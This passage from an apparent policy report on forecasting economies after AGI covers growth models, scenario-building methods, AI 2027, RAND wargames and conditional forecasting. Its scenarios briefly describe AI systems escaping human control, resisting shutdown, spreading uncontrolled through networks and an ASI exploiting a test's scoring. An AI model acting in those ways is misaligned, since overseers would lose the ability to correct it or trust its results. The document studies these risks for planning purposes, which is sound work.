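Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, use a similar production function over a much shorter period. In their model's extreme case, GDP growth reaches 15% a year. They divide occupations into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction. Only workers in cognitive occupations, about 62% of the total, are exposed to AI.

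The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it lowers the cost of doing them, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Other settings control how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
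| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
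| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The direct effect on productivity is roughly labour's share of income multiplied by the first three assumptions, with the gain measured in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because automation makes machines more profitable, so the economy builds 14% more of them.

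Bottlenecks explain the split in wages. As cognitive work gets cheaper, electricians and nursing assistants become the scarce input. In the extreme scenario, their gains almost exactly offset cognitive workers' losses, so total pay is about what it would have been without AI. Owners of capital receive 81% more. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off, but no government has ever made a transfer that large in response to a new technology.

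Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. This shows what popular beliefs imply, but it does not make that scenario more likely. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the data available in 2026 fit all three.

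Faster research contributes little. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Physical tasks still hold research back, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model also leaves out some of the ways better research could speed up automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard its estimates of research's effects as a likely lower bound.

The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model does not include rapid progress in robotics. The bottleneck formula shows how much this omission would matter later. Labour earns 60% of income in the model, and about 38% of that goes to occupations outside the cognitive group, so work that AI cannot do makes up about 23% of the economy. With s at 0.5, unlimited AI and unlimited machinery could raise output at most 4.4-fold, or about 12-fold if every cognitive worker moved into other work. At the extreme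 scenario's growth rate, the economy would reach the lower of these ceilings in about ten years. The results of a version that ran to 2050 would therefore depend mostly on the assumption that robots never become able to do physical work.

### Official projections to 2300

Some government analysts have to look much further ahead. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency published estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimates run to 2300 because the gas warms the planet for centuries. Their growth projections came from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The projections combined a statistical model of past growth in more than a hundred countries with a survey in which growth experts gave ranges for future income.

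A statistical model of the past has no mechanism for full automation, so growth from full automation could enter the projections only through the upper ends of the experts' ranges. Such growth is very hard to include because it compounds. From 2030 to 2300, growth of 2% a year would multiply an economy by about 210, and growth of 15% by about 2.5 × 10^16. If the second path had even a one-in-a-million chance, it would account for almost all of the average size of the economy in 2300. Physical limits would presumably end such growth long before then, but the projections don't include those limits and so can't be used to estimate when.

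Leaving out very rich futures affects the social cost of carbon less than most other uses of a growth forecast, because the agency gives a dollar of damage less weight when the people who suffer it are richer. In its central case, the weight is inversely proportional to income raised to the power of about 1.24. If damage grows in proportion to income, a future in which people are ten times richer adds 10^(1−1.24), or about 0.6, times as much to the estimate, so leaving such futures out changes the result only modestly. This weighting doesn't apply to pension or employment planning, so planners in those areas should not treat the same growth range as a bound on what AI could do.

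### Objections to the models

The bottleneck formula, Korinek and Suh's model and *GATE* all start from a fixed list of tasks, but technology has always created new ones. Korinek and colleagues let new tasks appear, but the user has to assume how many. They cite estimates that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation over the next 30 years. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are new combinations of old mental operations, so a machine that could do all of those operations could also do the new jobs. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result.

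That answer works well for jobs in which only the result matters, but less well where customers want a person to do the work. Jones notes that chess is more popular than ever, even though a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen. Trammell and Korinek add childcare, sport and religious services, and observe that real spending on horses and sailboats has never approached zero, even though engines took over most of their work. If such tastes are widespread, h may never reach zero, and total output would have a ceiling however capable machines become.

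Bottlenecks also create incentives to remove them. Genewein and colleagues point out that pressure to automate the tasks still requiring people would grow. Trammell and Korinek argue more precisely that if a machine can do a job at some price, however high, a high enough wage will eventually make the machine worth building. Inventions can also make a task unnecessary without automating it, as when a vaccine removes the need to nurse people who would otherwise have fallen ill. So an estimate of h based on today's jobs can support a ceiling for a few years, but it becomes less reliable the longer the forecast runs.

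GDP is a poor measure of such changes. In the example where the output of AI's half of the tasks has grown tenfold, doubling it again would raise total output by less than 5%, because people already have plenty of what AI makes. This result is defensible because prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, but prices do not capture how much better off people are for having the earlier units, or for having goods that nobody could buy before. Korinek and colleagues also leave out most of the value of AI that people use at home. The way people live could therefore change greatly even if GDP has a ceiling.

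The models also assume that property and institutions survive. Households own the machines, courts enforce contracts, and savers expect to keep their returns while output grows at 18% a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they omit catastrophic risks and political economy. The usual defence is that war, theft or the collapse of government would lower output, so a ceiling calculated for an orderly economy would still hold. This defence is persuasive for most disasters, but it does not support the models' results on wages or ownership.

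The defence fails if AI systems take control and produce for their own purposes. Human tasks limit output only because people are the customers, and some of what they want requires other people. AI systems producing for themselves would not need human judges, carers or chess players, so h could be zero, leaving only physical limits on output.

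## Building a set of scenarios

Physical and economic limits rule out almost none of the futures that people argue about. Analysts write scenarios to plan for particular futures within those limits. They want few enough scenarios for people to use, but enough that the real future will be reasonably close to at least one. An economist with a good model can run it thousands of times and see how widely the results spread. Nobody can do that for the world after AGI, so analysts have to decide for themselves how widely the scenarios should differ.

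Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND in the 1950s, took the word "scenario" from the film business. No general had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so Kahn wrote accounts of how one might start and unfold, and used them to look for gaps in official thinking. Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. His team separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. Heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, for example, makes high water downstream certain within days. The team saw that oil-exporting countries had good reasons to hold back production, so Shell's managers had at least considered a price shock before the one in 1973.

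### From 27 combinations to four scenarios

Suppose a finance ministry pays pensions out of taxes on wages and wants to know whether it could still do so after AGI. Its analysts start by asking how much the country's workers will earn in 2050 if someone builds AGI by 2035. The question needs an end date, here 2050, because otherwise the analysts could defend almost any scenario by saying it will happen eventually.

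The analysts then separate what is settled from what is open. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 is already alive, so the number of pensioners is nearly settled, although medical advances could change how long they live. Wages are open, and the analysts decide that they will depend mainly on how far AI progresses after AGI, how quickly employers adopt it, and who controls the systems.

Real projects start with many more variables. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 for its AI scenarios and kept nine. It looked for variables that were as independent of one another as possible and set aside those that were mostly causes or consequences of the others. Job losses, for example, depend largely on how well AI works without supervision.

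Each variable needs states that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so that the set can cover a driver that current models omit. The ministry's analysts have no idea what an ASI would do, but they know that by 2050 someone either will or will not have built one. If nobody has, the best systems either will or will not outperform the best individual experts at most cognitive tasks. That gives three states for progress. For adoption, the analysts use the share of today's paid cognitive work that AI does in 2050: under 10%, 10% to 50%, or over 50%. For control, they ask whether people can still correct or switch off the leading systems and, if so, whether one company or government runs most of them.

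Covering everything in this way makes some states enormous. "Someone has built ASI" includes both a world of plenty and human extinction.

Three variables with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The analysts now look for pairs of states that do not go together, because one bad pair removes every combination that contains it. They find four:

- **Progress stalls, and one organisation has control.** Fifteen years is long enough for rivals to copy systems that have stopped improving.
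- **Progress stalls, and nobody has control.** People would have years to learn how to contain the systems.
- **ASI exists, but adoption is slow.** Its owners would have strong reasons to use it widely.
- **Adoption is slow, and nobody has control.** Systems that do so little of the work would have few ways to resist a shutdown.

Each pair appears in three combinations, but two combinations contain two of the pairs, so excluding these pairs removes ten combinations and leaves 17. The table shows who could have control in each remaining combination.

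| Progress by 2050 | AI does under 10% of cognitive work | AI does 10–50% | AI does over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls below the best experts | Several organisations | Several | Several |
| Passes the best experts but not ASI | One or several | One, several or nobody | One, several or nobody |
| Reaches ASI | No combination left | One, several or nobody | One, several or nobody |

Checking pairs saves little work here, but a lot in larger sets. The Centre for Future Generations treated its nine variables as yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of answers. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores six variables from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of scores.

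None of the ministry's four pairs is a logical contradiction. For instance, a government could build an ASI and lock it away, and then adoption would be slow. Analysts who remove whatever seems odd are likely to remove the surprising future that scenarios should help people prepare for. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating AI race between the US and China unless AI could already greatly speed up AI research. That is doubtful, because governments can race towards a technology they merely expect to be decisive. The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models do no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible choice for testing policies, but the number of scenarios in which open models cause disasters therefore doesn't show how likely such disasters are.

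Consistency checks seldom reduce a set to a usable size. The four exclusions that the Centre describes would leave 210 of its 512 combinations, and its staff reached about ten by grouping similar ones. The Government Office for Science started with 32 combinations for an earlier set in 2023. Checks reduced them to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The ministry's analysts would benefit from keeping a list of everything they removed, with the reasons, so that they could restore the combination in which a government seals off an ASI if that did happen.

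Four scenarios that mix the states differently avoid two problems with a set of three. Three scenarios could cover all nine states: a stall with slow adoption and several organisations in control, better-than-expert systems with moderate adoption and one organisation in control, and ASI with fast adoption and nobody in control. But these run from mild to extreme, and busy readers tend to take the middle one as the forecast. (The three scenarios to 2030 from Anthropic's research institute have the same drawback.) This order also implies that faster progress always brings faster adoption.

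| Scenario | Progress | Adoption | Control | Wages in 2050 | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies | Stalls | Over 50% | Several | Office pay collapses, manual pay holds up | Prices keep falling while the best systems stop improving |
| One supplier | Passes experts | Under 10% | One | Most jobs survive, but AI profits go abroad | Rivals drop out, and the leader restricts access |
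| Rival ASIs | ASI | 10–50% | Several | Good pay only where people are still essential | Several developers pass the same tests within months, while employers still require human approval |
| Lost control | ASI | Over 50% | Nobody | The tax system may no longer exist | Operators repeatedly fail to correct or shut down systems |

A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Rising sales of AI chips would fit all four. The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its scenarios two numerical paths to check against events. One is the size of the largest training run, and the other is the best score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The Centre expects the test to stop being informative before scores reach about 1.7, which is about the point where people most need it. Its fastest scenario goes higher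 only because an ASI exploits the scoring.

### Why detail makes a story less probable

The analysts still have to write each combination out as a story. To write "One supplier", they would have to explain why the rivals dropped out and why no government broke up the monopoly. If they can't find a believable explanation, they have a reason to doubt the combination.

But every event they add makes the story less probable, because two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is alone. If a story has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 12% chance. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They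 asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and relations then to break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

Analysts who want probabilities should assign them to the combinations rather than the stories. The combination behind "Lost control" could be quite likely even though any particular account of how control is lost is almost certainly wrong.

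### One path with two endings

The best-known AI scenario has far more than 20 steps. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In mid-2026, for example, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research and builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which soon receives over 80% of the country's new AI chips. A prediction only that China will centralise its research would be more likely to prove correct, but naming the power plant makes the account sound better informed.

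The AI Futures Project has good reasons for writing such a detailed scenario. Working out the whole picture made its staff notice questions and connections they had missed, and precise claims let other people check later who was right. But these aren't reasons to believe the whole scenario, and the project itself describes *AI 2027* as its best guess and as one of many possible futures.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for any particular outcome. When it reached an ending, it threw the draft away and started again. After finishing one ending, it wrote another from roughly the same starting point to show a more hopeful possibility. In both, AI research speeds up enormously in late 2027. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes one branch as ending in an AI takeover and the other in a utopia, "sort of". The story continues until about 2030, when, according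 to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, people start to colonise space in the branch where developers align the AI.

*AI 2027* therefore narrates the period after AGI in as much detail as the period before it, but its writers consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research, which they call inherently much less predictable. Over that year, the scenario's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all people at all tasks, but the writers think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

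AI Futures Project's *About Us* calls April 2027 the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then, an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The writers thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had automated a research engineer. They also doubted that any AI company would soon have good enough security to stop China, and they saw the race getting closer. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. Everything in the scenario about superintelligence also comes after that month.

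The project also runs a four-hour exercise that starts from April 2027, and its results support this caution. In more than 30 runs, most groups reached superintelligence. The AI followed human intentions in some runs but not in others. Taiwan was sometimes invaded, and a few runs ended in a world war. These results reflect what the players found plausible, so the share of runs with a given outcome is not its real-world probability. Still, if one starting point leads to so many outcomes, two written endings can only be a small sample.

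Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm forecast. It was the writers' single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of one of the co-writers, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the team's next scenario, released in July 2026, as a wish list rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's six writers want to stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Planners call this approach backcasting. They choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

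### Parallel futures and official scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many lead the field. The two endings of each scenario share an opening until an event separates them, which helps readers see what the outcome depends on. For example, in "Plateau" a company bets on one last giant training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave, and society gets time to adapt to cheap and useful tools. If it succeeds, a rival soon publishes an equally capable model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows.

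The Centre gives no probabilities. Both endings of "Plateau" stop in 2029, before anyone has built AGI, while an ending in which people lose control of AI runs to 2032. A set like this makes it harder to mistake one story for the forecast, but it can't follow any of them as far as *AI 2027* does without becoming unreadable. It also needs frequent revision. During the eight months of work, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, so the Centre rewrote one of its fast endings to include more developers around the world.

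Official scenario sets stop at about the time AGI arrives. The Government Office for Science has five scenarios for 2030, again without probabilities, and leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. In two of the scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2029 or 2030. In another, "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at virtually all of them from 2029. The scenarios therefore describe only about a year after AGI arrives, followed by a few paragraphs on the years to 2040.

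Those paragraphs are more specific about futures that look more familiar. In "Augmented Growth", in which AI mostly helps workers, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In "Take-Off", growth "could reach unprecedented levels", but the paragraph gives no figure. The set has no scenario in which progress stops, because even the lowest capability score represents systems well beyond those of 2026.

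The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) does include that case. It describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and scores each from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. AGI and superintelligence appear only as variants of the fastest scenario. AGI, which the paper defines to include physical skills, scores 5 on all nine abilities. Superintelligence scores ">5" on seven and 5 on the two physical ones. The scale can't distinguish a system slightly better than people from one that is vastly better, although the future after AGI may depend most on that difference.

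Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities either, but they report that the experts they consulted expected something like the two middle scenarios. This gave some support for treating the middle as the forecast, though the experts had little confidence in their own predictions and the evidence ended in October 2025. The scenarios' own indicators now point to a faster path. In "Progress Continues", AI's time horizon on software tasks reaches 24 days by mid-2030. If it keeps growing from METR's 27 hours at the pace METR reported in November 2026, it will reach that level between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, depending on whether a day means eight hours of work or 24. The tests are not identical, and both are weighted towards work that computers can check, but these limitations don't easily explain a gap of more than two years.

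### Exercises about the day after AGI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises leave the ending to the players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour game in which 10 to 16 people act as the US president's senior security advisers. A massive cyberattack hits the country, and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's computer networks for no known reason. The game ends after the players recommend a response.

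RAND chose to run games because it expects US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and because games are useful for exploring problems whose structure nobody understands yet. In four runs, each with different players, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They concluded that the government needs a faster way to identify an attacker, backup systems for essential services, and a plan written in advance.

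*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game that stops even earlier. Players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the last turn, an American company claims to have crossed a threshold that represents AGI and asks for government help. Over six runs, how urgently players wanted to act depended on how they defined AGI and whether they thought reaching it first would give a country a lasting advantage.

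RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises. More runs will show more about how officials might behave, but not about how AGI would, because the designers decide in advance what the AI does.

The designs differ in how far they follow events after AGI:

| Design | Treatment of the time after AGI | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A detailed best guess with two branches | About 2030 |
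| Centre for Future Generations | Included in the faster scenarios only | 2029 in "Plateau", 2032 in an ending with loss of control |
| Government Office for Science | About a year, then a brief outlook | 2030, with the outlook to 2040 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Two variants of the fastest scenario | 2030 |
| RAND exercises | A crisis that players must manage | After two turns, sometimes with AGI still in dispute |

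### Fixing the unknown by rule

Analysts can also agree on a value for the unknown instead of trying to imagine it. American regulators did this for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a deep underground store for radioactive waste near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The waste is mostly tools, rags and protective clothing contaminated with plutonium from weapons work. Before the site could open, the US Department of Energy had to show that it would contain the waste for 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have been writing.

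Section 194.25 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires the department to assume that all features of the future during that period "remain what they are" at the time it submits its application, except for rock, groundwater and climate, which may change. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in its *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Compliance* that it had found no acceptable method for predicting society, science or languages so far ahead, whereas scientists could make plausible predictions about geology, water and climate. EPA's *Compliance Application Review Document (CARD) No.25* (2010) adds that the rule prevents "unverifiable and unbounded speculation". The rule also stops an applicant from choosing a convenient future, such as one in which people can cure every cancer.

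The rule requires the department to assume that companies will keep drilling in the region at the average rate of the past 100 years. The department must also assume a 1% chance in each century that someone will mine the site's minerals, which amounts to a 63% chance over 10,000 years. Nobody knows which minerals people will want by then, so the rule uses today's deposits as a proxy. These assumptions are arbitrary, but they are explicit, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

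The result is a projection, and it can't show how safe the site would be if society changed. The department has used the rule to leave out 16 factors, including new technology, population change, new kinds of mining and the warming caused by greenhouse gases, though it keeps natural changes in climate. A future society might drill a hundred times as often, or it might find and repair every leak. The calculation leaves out both dangers and remedies like these, so nobody can say whether it overstates the risk.

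We would lose much more by applying such a rule to AI. At WIPP, much of the containment comes from the salt and rock around the waste, which scientists can model. A pension forecast that held AI at its 2026 level until 2050 would leave out the variable that might matter most. It could still serve as a baseline, showing how much of a pension deficit comes from ageing alone, as long as nobody mistook it for a prediction.

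The baseline would also need frequent updates. The EPA reviews WIPP every five years, and each time "the present" means the date of the new application. Five-year updates are frequent enough for drilling in New Mexico, but AI is changing too quickly for them. According to the Government Office for Science, the time horizon of leading AI models rose from four minutes to 12 hours between March 2024 and February 2026.

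## Forecasts conditional on AGI

To cover the futures that a baseline with fixed AI leaves out, the finance ministry's analysts can make one forecast assuming AGI arrives by a given date and another assuming it doesn't, then weight each by its probability. Their ignorance about AGI then affects only one part of the calculation, and they can see how much it changes the result.

Suppose they want the probability of Y, that the country's workers will earn less in total in 2040 than they do today. The law of total probability gives

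P(Y) = P(Y given AGI) × P(AGI) + P(Y given no AGI) × P(no AGI)

The analysts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 0.5. Past data suggest a 0.1 chance that total pay will fall without AGI, so that scenario adds 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the overall probability of a fall, P(Y). The analysts have no idea what AGI would do to pay, so P(Y given AGI) could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the AGI scenario could add anywhere from 0 to 0.5. P(Y) is therefore between 0.05 and 0.55. When nothing is known about the outcome in one scenario, the range is as wide as the probability of that scenario, which here is 0.5.

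If the analysts can defend the claim that P(Y given AGI) is at least 0.3, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.55. More research on the branch without AGI would not narrow it. If the probability of Y without AGI turned out to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, both ends of the range would rise by 0.05.

The range also depends on P(AGI), which people dispute, partly because they define AGI differently. If P(AGI) could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing is known about P(Y | AGI), then P(Y) could be anything from 0.02 to 0.82.

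### What a narrower range costs

The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning, which he calls partial identification, for problems such as surveys with missing answers. If a fifth of the people in a survey don't reply, a statistician can only narrow the unemployment rate to a range of 20 percentage points without making assumptions about those people. The world after AGI is also unobserved, so narrowing a forecast of it requires assumptions about what it will be like.

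Manski warns that stronger assumptions buy narrower ranges at the price of credibility. The ministry's example shows the trade:

| Assumption about P(Y given AGI) | Range for P(Y) | What the analysts would have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 to 0.55 | Only the two original inputs |
| At least 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.55 | AGI would often replace workers faster than new work appears |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.40 | The same, and that pay would often hold up anyway |
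| Exactly 0.5 | 0.30 | A trustworthy model of the economy after AGI |

A minister would probably find the last row most useful, but all its extra precision comes from the assumption that is hardest to defend. A range of 0.05 to 0.55 is not much help to someone setting a tax rate, though it does show that the disagreement is about the AGI branch and that better labour statistics won't settle it.

The method works because a probability can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. The average of a quantity with no ceiling, such as GDP, can't be bounded this way, but its median can be if AGI is unlikely enough. If the chance of AGI is 20%, the overall median for GDP must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the forecast without AGI, whatever GDP would be with AGI. Once the chance of AGI reaches 50%, the median has no useful bound either.

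### Conditional trees

Analysts can learn more about a distant scenario by finding nearer events that would change their view of it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested a way to find such events. A conditional tree is a small network of yes-or-no questions leading to one distant "ultimate question". Each fork shows the chance of the nearer event and the revised chance of the distant one. The study's ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000.

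The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise that probability. They picked the best event, gave their revised probability if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

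A question is worth asking if its answer is uncertain and would change the distant forecast. The study's measure, value of information, combines the two. Let p be the current probability of the distant outcome, c the nearer event, and q and r the revised probabilities if c does and doesn't happen. Then

Value = P(c) × D(q, p) + P(not c) × D(r, p)

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how much the news changes the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the value of learning the final answer itself, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), to get a percentage of the maximum.

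One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. They saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, their bank accounts or the internet. If that happened, they would raise their extinction estimate a hundredfold, to 10%. The question of whether it will happen is worth 25% of the maximum for this person. By the same formula, an event with a 40% chance that doubled the risk to 0.2% would be worth about 4%.

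Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the questions and compared them with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few forecasters that difference could be due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also a little unfair, because the platforms' questions weren't written to identify warning signs of extinction.

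The best question was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world's response would fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. It scored 6.3% of the maximum on average, so even the best warning sign would leave nearly all of the superforecasters' uncertainty in place. That score also depended heavily on one person, and two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between surveys a few months apart. The method is promising, but the ranking of particular questions is too noisy to rely on.

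A more basic difficulty, as *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* points out, is that people who disagree often divide up the world differently. An event that is decisive in one person's model may not appear in another's. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute invites anyone to forecast extinction, four of the nearer events and the links between them. The best test will come when the nearer questions resolve and, from 2030, people can begin to check whether forecasters who see a warning sign revise their estimates as much as they said they would.

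### What panels expect if progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied conditional forecasting to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave overall forecasts, then forecasts conditional on each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance software job that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, which is a higher bar than AGI.

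On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table gives each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century. Participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Annual GDP growth 2045–49, overall | If rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
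| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of 3.5%, far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's models of full automation. The economists' reasons include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political trouble.

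The economists' forecasts also show why it helps to separate the scenarios. For 2025 to 2029, their median growth forecasts are 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. If the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 40%, the weighted figure would rise only to 2.7%. For anyone who shares the economists' view of how AI affects growth, exactly when it arrives therefore makes little difference to the forecast.

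Karger and colleagues found the same pattern when they broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This result contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. It also suggests that P(Y given AGI) deserves more research than P(AGI).

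The result is somewhat weaker than it looks. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured machines slightly better than people and another something close to ASI. Karger and colleagues count this difference as disagreement about economics, though they think the effect is small. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn answers towards historical values, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. The scenarios describe 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050. Someone who assumes slow progress to 2030 can still expect AGI in 2035, so the gap between forecasts under the slow and rapid scenarios probably understates the difference AGI would make.

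The institute also regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In February 2026, the panel's members gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. Later waves covered topics other than the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people cannot now eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. The experts' doubt about happiness matches the earlier survey, in which economists expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 6.5 out of 10 after rapid progress and 6.7 overall.

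### Conditions that nobody can settle

A conditional forecast means little unless people can later agree on whether the condition came true. In LEAP's first results, the institute presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, explains that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the closest description of AI in 2030. After readers objected, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose it. The difference is large, because someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of them will.

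A condition can also combine futures that have little in common. One question in the conditional trees study was whether the world would have "no aligned AGI" by 2070. The answer is yes if nobody has built AGI or if someone has built one that doesn't do what people intend. The concerned experts thought a yes would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters thought it would cut the risk by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took a yes to mean no AGI of any kind. Separate branches for no AGI, aligned AGI and unaligned AGI would have removed the ambiguity.

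Their question writers had a good way to avoid such problems. They checked each draft for cases where the answer would be yes without the event they cared about, and cases where the event would happen but the answer would be no. They turned the question about people losing access to voting and banking into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The drawback is that a precise threshold excludes very similar cases, such as freezing the assets of 0.9%.

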